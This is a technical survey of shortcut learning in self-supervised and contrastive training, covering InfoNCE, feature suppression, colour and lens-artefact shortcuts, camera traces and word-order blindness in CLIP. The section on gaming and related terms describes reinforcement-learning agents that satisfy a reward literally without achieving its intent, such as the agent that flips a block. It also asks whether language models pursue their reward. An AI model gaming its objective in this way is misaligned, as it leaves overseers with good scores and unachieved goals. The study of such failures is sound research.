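# Proxy objective failure in self-supervised and contrastive training

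## Proxy objectives in training without labels

In self-supervised training, a machine learning model learns from unlabelled data. The training signal comes from the data or from the model's own outputs. For example, a program may hide part of a photograph for the model to fill in, or cut two pieces out of a photograph for the model to match. Designers don't need the output of these tasks. They set them because they expect a model that does them well to also learn something useful, such as how to recognise the objects in a picture. This is the intended target, and the score that training optimises in its place is the proxy objective. The proxy fails when a model finds a way to score well without capturing the target, which is called a shortcut.

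### Why substitute tasks replace labels

Labelling takes human time, and only specialists can label some data, such as medical scans. Labels also narrow what a model learns. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) observe in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that networks trained to classify images lack information about colour and the number of objects, which matters little for classification but is useful for captioning. They propose training models to predict one part of the data from another instead. A stretch of speech and the stretch after it depend on the same causes, such as the current word and the voice, so a model that predicts one from the other should learn to represent those causes.

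The usual test of whether a substitute task has produced a useful representation is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the trained encoder (the network that turns an input into a vector, its representation), run labelled examples through it and train a linear classifier on the vectors. Van den Oord and colleagues tested an encoder this way on 100 hours of recorded English, with 41 speech sounds, or phones, as the classes. The probe classified phones with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for the same architecture trained with labels. Accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead the model was trained to predict. The 64.6% came from predicting twelve steps ahead, while a model that predicted only two steps, or 20 milliseconds, scored 28.5%, barely better than the untrained network. Sound changes so little over 20 milliseconds that a model can predict it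 without learning to distinguish phones.

A linear probe can also miss information that a representation contains. A classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5% from the same frozen vectors, so they contained information about phones that no linear rule could extract. And a probe needs labels for its target, which the designers of a self-supervised system may not have.

### Four families of objective

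*Contrastive* losses pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart. A matching pair is usually two views of one input, where a view is an altered copy or a part of the input, such as a crop of a photograph. The other inputs in the training batch serve as the non-matching examples, or negatives.

*Predictive* losses score a guess about something the model has not seen. In data space the guess is the item itself, for example the next word of a sentence. In latent space it is the item's representation. The case for the latent version is economy: an image may hold thousands of bits and its class label, with 1,024 categories, only 10, so a model that must get every pixel right spends most of its capacity on detail. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, treat latent prediction as a class of its own and write its loss as

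$$L = \left\| g(f(c)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar f(t)) \right\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the visible context, $t$ the hidden part, $f$ the encoder, $\bar f$ a second encoder, often a slow-moving average of the first, and $g$ a small network that makes the prediction. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the target vector as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. Because encoders produce both the prediction and the target, the loss falls to zero if both are the same constant vector for every input. This failure is called collapse, and the loss value alone cannot rule it out. Dutta and colleagues credit the asymmetry between the two branches with preventing collapse in practice.

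*Reconstructive* losses measure the error between an input and a copy rebuilt from a compressed or damaged form, $\|x - D(E(\tilde x))\|^2$, where $E$ is an encoder, $D$ a decoder and $\tilde x$ the damaged input. A constant representation does badly because the decoder cannot rebuild many different images from one vector. The weakness of these losses is that they sum the error over pixels, so a wide stretch of sky gets more weight than a small bird.

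*Agreement-based* losses reward a model for matching its own outputs, without using negatives or an outside answer. The image methods BYOL and SimSiam match the representations of two views, while other methods compare several answers from one language model to the same question. The obvious danger is complete collapse, but there are milder forms. *GCCM* (2026) describes a method for predicting labels on graphs, with a consistency term that compares two predictions for the same node or graph. A model can satisfy this term by ignoring the noisy labels in its input. GCCM addresses this by adding negatives from other nodes or graphs, which makes the loss contrastive. Categories of loss can overlap in other methods too. For example, van den Oord and colleagues' method predicts future representations and scores the predictions contrastively.

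### InfoNCE in numbers

The common contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. For an input $x$, its matching view $x^+$ and $N-1$ negatives $x_i^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two representations, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right candidate in a multiple-choice question with $N$ options. A low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity.

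Suppose a batch contains four photographs: a red car, a white dog, a green parrot and a blue boat. For each photograph, the encoder gives the matching view a similarity of 1 and the three others 0, with a temperature of 0.1. The numerator is $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and the denominator is 22,026 plus three times $e^0$, or 22,029. The probability is therefore 0.99986 and the loss about 0.00014, against 1.39 for an encoder that cannot tell the four apart. The loss depends only on the similarities, so an encoder that represents only the dominant colour can score as well as one that represents the object. Recognising objects lowers the loss only when colour doesn't distinguish the photographs. If the boat were red too, the colour encoder would give the car a second perfect match, and the loss for the car would be about 0.69. Real image encoders have matched crops by their colours.

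Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Zero-Flow Encoders*. They pasted a different random patch over a ninth of each image in STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, so that two views of a picture had the same patch in the corner. They then trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. A linear probe on its representation scored 10.00%, the same as guessing, compared with 70.23% without the patches. In a parallel run on another image set, the training loss fell quickly to almost nothing. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, still scored 56.14% with the patches in place; the patch accounts for only a ninth of the pixels. The experiment proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common, since the patch that identifies each picture was added artificially. On clean pictures, the contrastive encoder beat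 the masked autoencoder by almost 15 points with a much simpler network, so the comparison is also less favourable to reconstruction than it looks.

InfoNCE has a second interpretation, in terms of information. The mutual information of two views is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. van den Oord and colleagues showed that

$$I(x; x^+) \ge \log N - L$$

so a low loss guarantees that the views share at least a certain amount. The loss cannot fall below zero, and the guarantee therefore stops at $\log N$: 2 bits for a batch of 4 and 12 bits for a batch of 4,096. Each further bit requires a batch twice the size. Natural images probably share far more than 12 bits between views, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes, and once an encoder has captured enough to pick out the match, the rest earns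 almost nothing. An average colour stored at the usual 8 bits each for red, green and blue has room for 24. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested the consequence on images in which they controlled the competing features. A few bits of an easy feature could suppress the learning of the others, and sometimes prevented it altogether.

The bound is also looser than many users assumed. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE does not equal the mutual information for any finite number of candidates. If the true value is 2 bits, four candidates yield at most 1.19 bits and sixty-four at most 1.93. Their corrected loss estimates mutual information well but did not improve the representations on later tasks, which counts against the popular idea that contrastive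 learning works by maximising mutual information. A low loss shows that the encoder kept some minimum number of shared bits, but not which ones.

### Three causes of failure

A model can reach a low loss but learn the wrong representation for different reasons. We can distinguish between them by comparing the loss of the intended solution with the loss of the solution that training found.

Sometimes the intended solution has a higher loss than an unintended one, so better optimisation makes the result worse. Designers of image encoders often distort the colours of each view at random so that the encoder can't match views by colour. The encoder with the lowest loss then discards colour, which is a failure if the target task depends on it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that such an encoder can do badly at telling red cars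 from yellow ones. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) reports that the stronger the colour distortion in training, the less the representations revealed about an image's colour histogram.

Hard negatives have a similar effect. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) consider a batch in which the matching view and all the negatives share a feature, such as the colour red. They prove that every encoder with minimal loss suppresses that feature, meaning that the encoder's outputs follow the same distribution whatever the feature's value. The proof relies on idealised assumptions of evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives.

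In the batch of four photographs, both solutions reach the same loss, so the loss does not favour the object over the colour. Robinson and colleagues prove more generally, under the same assumptions, that for any feature, an encoder that distinguishes its values and another that suppresses it can both reach the minimum loss. In the limit of many negatives, minimising InfoNCE requires views of one input to land together and different inputs to spread evenly over a sphere, and an encoder can meet both requirements with a single evenly distributed feature. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) describes a more extreme case. If no altered copy of one picture could also be a copy of another, one can shuffle a trained encoder's vectors among the pictures, giving each picture and its copies the vector of some other picture, without changing the loss.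 But the vectors for dogs and cats may now be randomly mixed, and a linear classifier can do very badly on them.

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) give reasons to expect that when several solutions tie for the lowest loss, training will favour an unintended one. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to favour simple solutions, which in their analysis are those with the smallest weights. For a linear model and a loss closely related to InfoNCE, they prove that the minimum with the smallest weights suppresses relevant features if the representation has too few dimensions, or if the alterations between views preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. The proofs do not extend to deep networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

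Even when the intended solution has the lowest loss, training may stop short of it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) describe how this could happen in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*. Suppose an encoder is the best possible for a small number of output dimensions, too few to hold everything about the input. Padding its vectors with zeros up to a larger number of dimensions leaves all similarities unchanged, so the loss stays the same and its slope at that point is still zero. The best possible loss barely improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so a richer encoder would reduce it very little. However, the proof allows the padded solution to be either a local minimum or a saddle point, a place that is flat but has a way down, and gradient descent can often leave a saddle point. Robinson and colleagues hold that suppression is built into the loss and does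 not come merely from poor optimisation. Longer training or a better optimiser therefore helps only if Li and colleagues are right about the case at hand.

### Gaming, shortcuts and two related terms

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have names for similar failures. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns actions that earn reward. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

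Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it did well on similar test images but no better than chance when the positions changed. Work on self-supervised training uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any solution that scores well on the proxy objective but fails to achieve the intended goal, whether or not the data change.

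*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was an early demonstration, under the name "objective robustness failure". Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure rarer.

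*Goodhart's law* is the oldest of the four and comes from economics. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In specification gaming, the objective is wrong, and anyone who looks at the flipped block can see this during training. In shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation, two rules fit the training data equally well, and the difference shows only when the data change. Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the system take actions and do so capably. Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure under optimisation pressure, but doesn't specify which solution causes the failure. Robinson and colleagues found a small instance of it when they trained 33 encoders on images that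 varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Of the three causes above, an objective that penalises the intended solution corresponds to specification gaming, and a tie between solutions corresponds to shortcut learning. The third, training that stops too early, is an ordinary optimisation failure that none of the four terms fits well.

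The term "gaming" can arguably apply to a network that only turns pictures into vectors, because the definition refers to behaviour and outcome, not to motive. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task and explicitly not the learning algorithm. Koch and colleagues ascribe an objective to a system only where doing so helps to predict its behaviour, a test they take from the philosophical idea of the intentional stance. They do not assume that the system represents the objective internally.

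The objection to "gaming" is that it suggests a player who knows the rule's purpose and evades it. Geirhos and colleagues remark that no network could have inferred the intended solution to the stars and moons task from the training images, and the same holds for an encoder trained on a batch in which colour and object coincide. The test of Koch and colleagues also counts against the word, because "it computes the dominant colour" predicts everything that such an encoder does, and attributing an aim to it adds nothing to the prediction. For encoders, then, "gaming" is defensible only as a description of behaviour, and "shortcut" is less misleading. The question is more open for language models that are rewarded for the answers they generate, because these systems do act, and describing them as pursuing the reward may help to predict what they will do next.

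## Image encoders that match pictures by colour and lens artefacts

Colour was a source of shortcuts before contrastive methods became popular. The first discussion of the problem in self-supervised image training concerned a 2015 puzzle task in which almost invisible colour fringes revealed the answer.

### Patches placed by chromatic aberration

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) took a 96 by 96 pixel patch from a photograph and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it, then trained a network to predict the second patch's position. They expected this to require knowledge of objects, since placing an ear relative to an eye is easier if one recognises the cat. They rejected another task, detecting photographs with one patch swapped in from a different picture, because the network could solve it using colour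 and lighting alone.

They also foresaw that the network might use textures and lines that run from one patch into the next, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between neighbouring patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

Neither measure removed chromatic aberration. A camera lens bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves green and magenta fringes along edges, which vary with distance and direction from the centre of the picture. A network that detects these fringes can locate each patch in the picture and subtract one location from the other to get their relative position, regardless of what the patches show.

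Doersch and colleagues discovered this when they looked up which patches had the most similar representations. Some patches matched others from the same place in different photographs, regardless of content, and the matches had similar fringes. To confirm the cause, they trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the green-magenta colour component, the error rose to 0.321. This increase is better evidence than either error's distance from chance, because any predictor looks good on its best tenth of images.

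They removed this component with a matrix that multiplies the colour of every pixel:

$$B = I - \frac{a^T a}{a a^T}, \qquad a = [-1, 2, -1]$$

For example, a pixel on a green fringe might have the values 100 for red, 160 for green and 100 for blue. The matrix changes all three to 120, which is a neutral grey. The other fix, colour dropping, replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch with faint random noise.

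The two fixes worked about equally well. On a standard object detection test, networks pretrained on the puzzle scored 45.7% with the matrix and 46.3% with colour dropping. The same network scored 39.8% without pretraining, and a network pretrained on labelled photographs scored 54.2%. Doersch and colleagues give no detection score for a network pretrained without either fix, so their experiments show that a network can detect chromatic aberration, but not how much this harmed the representation.

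Even with the fixes, the puzzle was an imperfect test of object recognition. The network chose the right position 38.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and people did about as well as the network. When Doersch and colleagues took patches only from inside labelled objects, accuracy was almost the same, at 39.2%, so the layout of the rest of the scene was nearly as useful for solving the puzzle as the objects were.

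Later fixes tried to keep more of the colour. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes chroma blurring, which separates each image into lightness and two colour channels and blurs only the colour channels. This removes the colour fringes but keeps broad areas of colour.

### Crops matched by colour

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which trains an encoder to match two altered crops of the same photograph. With the paper's usual batch of 4,096 photographs, each crop has one match and 8,190 negatives. Doersch and colleagues had rejected a similar task because the colours of a crop can reveal which photograph it came from.

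When Chen and colleagues altered images in only one way, the encoder matched almost all pairs correctly, but linear probes on its representations performed poorly. They plotted histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms, and the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. They conjectured that networks use this shortcut when the views differ only by cropping, and recommended combining cropping with random colour distortion.

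Stronger distortion improved the representations. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, linear-probe accuracy rose from 59.6% at an eighth of the standard strength to 63.2% at full strength. Over the same range, the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. The distortion therefore seems to fix a problem specific to the matching task rather than help image recognition in general.

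The effect is much larger when colour distortion is absent altogether. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced the negative-free method BYOL, compares the linear-probe accuracy of both methods on ImageNet:

| Alterations used in training | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| All except colour jitter | 63.7% | 71.8% |
| All except conversion to greyscale | 61.9% | 70.3% |
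| All except both colour alterations | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Cropping and colour only | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Cropping only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Colour jitter and random greyscale conversion can largely substitute for each other, but removing both lowers ImageNet accuracy by 22 percentage points for SimCLR and nine for BYOL. BYOL's encoder never has to pick a match out of thousands of candidates, a task that a colour histogram solves well.

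These results fit the histogram explanation but do not prove it, since none of the experiments looked inside the encoder for a histogram. Colour distortion may also help in another way. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) models it as a random change in the brightness of each colour channel. If a crop shows only one kind of thing, such as fur, this change can bring it closer to a crop from another picture of the same class. In the model, adding colour distortion to cropping halves the smallest distance between different images of one class, so training pushes the encoder more strongly to group them together. The effect is weaker for crops with mixed content, which may partly explain why colour distortion performs badly without random cropping. In a SimCLR experiment that altered only one of the two views, colour distortion alone gave 18.8% accuracy,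 compared with 56.3% for colour distortion and cropping together.

Such alterations are usually thought to teach the encoder to ignore properties that don't matter. *Feature Dropout* (2022) investigates an alternative, that they keep one feature from crowding out the others. If that is right, the alterations need only make colour unreliable enough that the encoder must also learn other features, and the encoder doesn't have to ignore colour entirely.

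Chen and colleagues also removed a shortcut that came from their networks' batch normalisation rather than from the content of the pictures. Batch normalisation rescales activations by the mean and variance of the batch. When a batch is split across many processors, each usually calculates these statistics from its own portion. Both views of a photograph are on the same processor, so an encoder can use the differences in statistics between processors to find matches without improving its representations. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the statistics across all processors.

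### An adversary that removes shortcuts

All of these fixes depended on a researcher noticing the shortcut. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to automate the search. They put a second network, which they called a lens, between the image and the encoder. The lens makes small changes to the image that raise the encoder's loss on the substitute task, while the encoder trains to lower that loss. The loss for the lens is

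$$L_{\text{lens}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \| x_i - \mathrm{lens}(x_i) \|^2$$

In the simplest version, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the encoder's loss with the sign reversed. The second term penalises changes to the image, and a larger $\lambda$ permits fewer of them. Without this term, the lens could erase the picture. The method assumes that the features easiest for an encoder to exploit are also the easiest for an adversary to remove.

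Minderer and colleagues first tested this assumption with shortcuts they had planted. The encoder had to tell how far a small photograph had been rotated, and each picture contained either a tiny arrow or an artificial colour shift that revealed the answer. A linear probe for the ten object classes reached 17.8% accuracy with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift. With the lens, accuracy rose to 76.8% and 73.5%, not far below the 81.8% for pictures without a planted shortcut.

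The gains on ordinary ImageNet photographs were smaller, with linear-probe accuracy rising by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four substitute tasks, including rotation and patch placement. The lens's changes also showed what the encoders relied on. In the patch task, the lens mostly altered colour fringes at sharp edges, the cue that Doersch and colleagues had found by hand. In the task of matching altered copies of an image, it changed the colour of the whole picture, which is further evidence that encoders match images by their dominant colour.

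One objection is that a feature that makes the training task easy can also be useful for later tasks. In the rotation task, the lens altered dogs' eyes and noses, which help to show which way up a picture is but also help to recognise a dog. Minderer and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance which features a later task will need, so they ran each image through the encoder twice, with and without the lens, and joined the two representations. For most tasks they also trained the encoder on both versions of the images.

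"Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning" claims that joining the representations of the altered and original images means shortcut removal never reduces the information available. This is true of the encoder's input, but an encoder trained with the lens might still represent an unaltered image less fully than one trained without it. The risk is greatest for the image-matching task, where the encoder trained only on altered images because of memory limits. The measured loss was small, however, and representations from the lens alone still beat the ordinary ones on all four tasks, by 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet.

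The results for SimCLR support the objection more strongly. The lens reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much as SimCLR's own alterations do, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy at every strength. Across 19 other tasks, the average score rose from 48.8% to 51.5%, but the score on the natural-image tasks among them fell from 51.1% to 50.0%. The texture and colour that the lens removed apparently helped with ordinary photographs but interfered with other kinds of task.

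### How a few shared bits displace an object

Chen, Luo and Li constructed images that made it possible to measure how strongly one feature displaces another, an effect they call *feature suppression*.

One dataset consisted of ImageNet photographs, each overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit so that both views of a photograph contained the same digit. As the number of distinct digit images in the training set increased, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Networks trained with object labels were barely affected, so the objects were still recognisable under the digits, but SimCLR did not need them to match the two views.

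A second dataset contained two digits of different sizes on a blank canvas. When both were 20 pixels wide, a linear probe recognised them with 98.7% accuracy. When one digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. A network trained with labels still recognised the small digit with 99.0% accuracy. Chen, Luo and Li found that SimCLR could learn from images with eight digits of equal size without loss of accuracy, so the number of objects alone did not cause the problem.

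In the clearest experiment, Chen, Luo and Li added extra channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, and filled them with a random binary number. The number was the same at every pixel and the alterations did not change it, so it was identical in both views. On a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the visible picture completely. Changing the batch size or the type of contrastive loss did not prevent this.

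To see why in a simplified case, suppose a batch contains 1,024 photographs and an encoder reads only the random bits and distinguishes different numbers perfectly.

1. Before training, the encoder can only guess, and its loss is about $\ln 1024 = 6.9$.
2. With 4 bits there are 16 possible numbers, so about 64 other photographs share the number of any given one. The encoder cannot separate these, and its loss is about 4.2.
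3. With 10 bits, only one other photograph shares the number on average, and the loss is about 0.6.
4. With 15 bits, only about one photograph in 32 shares its number with another in the batch. The loss is about 0.02, which is all that learning about objects could still save.

The training signal shrinks along with the loss. In InfoNCE, the strength of the pull towards the matching view is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the encoder assigns to the match. At the start $1-p$ is almost 1, but with 15 bits it averages less than 0.02. The encoder also learns the bits sooner than it learns objects, because the bits are the same at every pixel and a very simple filter can detect them. Recognising an object from two different crops takes many steps of processing, and little signal remains by the time the encoder could do it.

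This explains why 15 bits can suppress everything else, but not why accuracy starts to fall after only a few bits, when much of the loss remains. One likely reason is that object features differ somewhat between crops. SimCLR's loss compares vectors of fixed length, so any part of a vector that depends on the object makes the two views agree less well than the bits alone would.

Larger batches help little because the loss can reward at most $\log N$ of shared information. Chen, Luo and Li calculate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. BYOL also suffered from suppression in preliminary tests, so removing the negatives does not solve the problem. The random bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which must reconstruct the picture as well as the bits. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic. Cameras do not add 15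 perfectly preserved bits to every pixel, though colours and compression can have a similar effect.

### Lower loss with worse features

If encoders learn easy features because these make matching too easy, making matching harder might help. Robinson and colleagues tested this on images of shapes that varied in colour, form and texture, with ten options for each. They had found that encoders with lower loss on these images tended to be worse at recognising shape and texture. The same pattern held on photographs overlaid with digits, where encoders with lower loss were better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects.

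Two changes made matching harder: lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to negatives that already look similar to the image, and selecting such hard negatives more often. Both improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Easier matching had the opposite effect. Colour needs little training in any case, since a linear probe can decode it well even from an untrained network.

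The trade-off arises because encoders suppress any feature shared by the match and all the negatives. For an encoder that relies on colour, the hardest negatives are those of the same colour as the match. When these dominate the loss, colour no longer helps identify the match, and the encoder must use shape or texture instead. But the loss then also rewards retaining colour less, so the encoder suppresses colour instead of shape or texture.

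*Implicit feature modification* is their attempt to avoid the trade-off. It makes the existing features less useful for matching without holding any of them constant. After the encoder has produced its vectors, an adversary moves the matching vector away from the image's own vector and moves the negatives towards it. The best such moves have an exact formula, so the method needs almost no extra computation:

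$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity to the match, $s_i^-$ the similarity to each negative and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. The encoder trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so training still favours keeping the features it already uses.

In the earlier example of four photographs, with a temperature of 0.1, the loss was 0.00014. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the modified loss is about 0.001, or seven times as much. The change is equivalent to counting every negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, which is 7.4 times here. An encoder that relies on a shortcut therefore receives a training signal for longer, but the formula does not determine which feature it will learn next.

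On the controlled images, the method improved how well the encoder represented colour, shape and texture at once, at all three temperatures tested. The gains on more realistic data were modest. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the share of variance explained for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but predictions of a breathlessness score hardly changed. Robinson and colleagues note that some of the gains on the scans were not statistically significant.

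### Later remedies and hidden camera traces

More recent remedies change either the negatives or the objective. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio encoders, cites a 2024 method that takes the negatives for each example from its own cluster of similar examples. Robinson and colleagues' result suggests that this has a drawback, because training then does less to make the encoder represent whatever the members of a cluster have in common. Wang and colleagues, who had made SimCLR fail with random corner patches, replace the goal of maximising mutual information with a direct test of conditional independence. They report that the patches do not make their encoder fail.

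Robinson and colleagues' definition of suppression covers only features that are lost completely. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to leukaemia diagnosis, defines suppression as the representation's failure to fully capture at least one of a list of target features. This newer definition includes partial losses, and under it, whether suppression has occurred depends on what the representation is for.

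Many widely used encoders still pick up traces of the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to test 47 encoders for properties such as the amount of JPEG compression and the make of camera. They masked 95% of each image to keep the probes from guessing the camera from the subject of the photograph. For every encoder trained to match images with captions, the probes identified the make more than 20% of the time, and for some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

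Self-supervised encoders trained on images alone generally retained the fewest traces of compression, sharpening and resizing. Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is due to strong image alterations during training, which the caption-trained encoders did not undergo. If so, the alterations that researchers introduced to stop crops from matching by colour also removed many subtler cues.

These traces can change which images an encoder treats as similar. In the representation of CLIP, a widely used image-text encoder, an average of 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). For DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, the average was 54%.

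Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this sensitivity in *Invisible Shortcuts*. Traces of the camera can help predict a label or caption because, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and varied how closely the setting matched the object class. With no correlation, a linear probe on the trained network identified the setting barely better than chance. As the correlation grew, the probe improved and accuracy on ordinary photographs eventually fell. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the experiment had not manipulated, such as the make of camera.

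These networks learned from labels or captions, so the experiment does not directly explain shortcuts in contrastive training on images alone. In that kind of training, a trace can help even if it does not correlate with the subject, because two crops of a photograph come from the same camera and file. Any trace that survives the alterations can help the network match the crops.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested remedies. In a network trained with labels, combining colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion greatly reduced sensitivity to camera and processing traces. For encoders that were already trained, they added a linear layer and trained it to prevent a classifier from identifying the JPEG setting. This resembles Minderer and colleagues' lens, but it alters the representation instead of the image and needs labels for the trace it should remove. The added layer reduced sensitivity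 in image-text, supervised and self-supervised encoders. Removing the traces is not always desirable, because they partly explain why some encoders are good at telling generated images from real photographs.

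## Image-text encoders that ignore word order

A photograph and its caption share mainly a subject, whereas two crops of a photograph share its colours and the traces of its camera. An encoder that matches photographs with captions therefore has to learn something about what the pictures show. But it can do very well by learning which things are in a picture, without learning which of them is doing what to the other.

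### Matching in a batch

The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Each training step has three parts:

1. The program draws a batch of $N$ pairs at random. For the original CLIP, $N$ was about 32,000.
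2. It computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns.
3. It applies InfoNCE to each row, where the model must find the caption for an image, and to each column, where it must find the image for a caption.

A text encoder that ignores word order is called a bag-of-words model. It gives "the horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" the same vector. Suppose a batch contains the first caption with its picture and three other pairs, about a bus, a bowl of soup and a child on a swing. If matching pairs have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the loss is 0.00014, as in the earlier example of four photographs. If the batch also includes the caption "the grass eats the horse", that caption has a similarity of 1 to the picture of the horse too. The right caption then gets a probability of only one half, and the loss for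 that picture rises to 0.69. An encoder that took account of word order would avoid this increase.

Random batches seldom contain the reversed caption. If one of the 400 million captions were the reverse of a given caption, the chance of drawing it in the same batch would be about 1 in 12,500. Learning word order would then reduce the loss for that picture by less than 0.0001 on average. A larger dataset with the same mix of captions would not help, because the chance depends only on the batch size and the share of reversed captions. For the horse and the grass, that share is probably zero, because there are no photographs of grass eating a horse.

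### Tests of attributes, relations and order

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. In the relation test, the model sees a picture and must choose between a caption such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution test swaps properties, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. In the order tests, the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. These captions come from COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of photographs with human-written descriptions.

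CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 46% and 59% on the order tests, where guessing would score 20%, so it does not ignore word order completely. Other image-text models had different weaknesses. BLIP and X-VLM scored 88% and 87% on attributes, but Flava scored only 24% on relations. BLIP also gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a picture of a horse eating grass.

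Standard evaluations had not revealed this because they measure retrieval, the same task that CLIP trains on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in every COCO caption and repeated the evaluation. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the 5,000 pictures with the original captions and for 34.1% with the shuffled ones. They call such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's drop, but a model can evidently do much of the task without word order. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Tejankar and colleagues trained image-text models on bags of words instead of captions, with little harm to image classification.

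To fix this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP (trained it further) on COCO with the missing captions added to each batch, and called the result NegCLIP. For each caption, a program made a false version by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. The false captions counted as wrong answers for every image and had no matching image of their own. Each batch also included pictures similar to those already in it. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of CLIP on COCO without the false captions or the added pictures.

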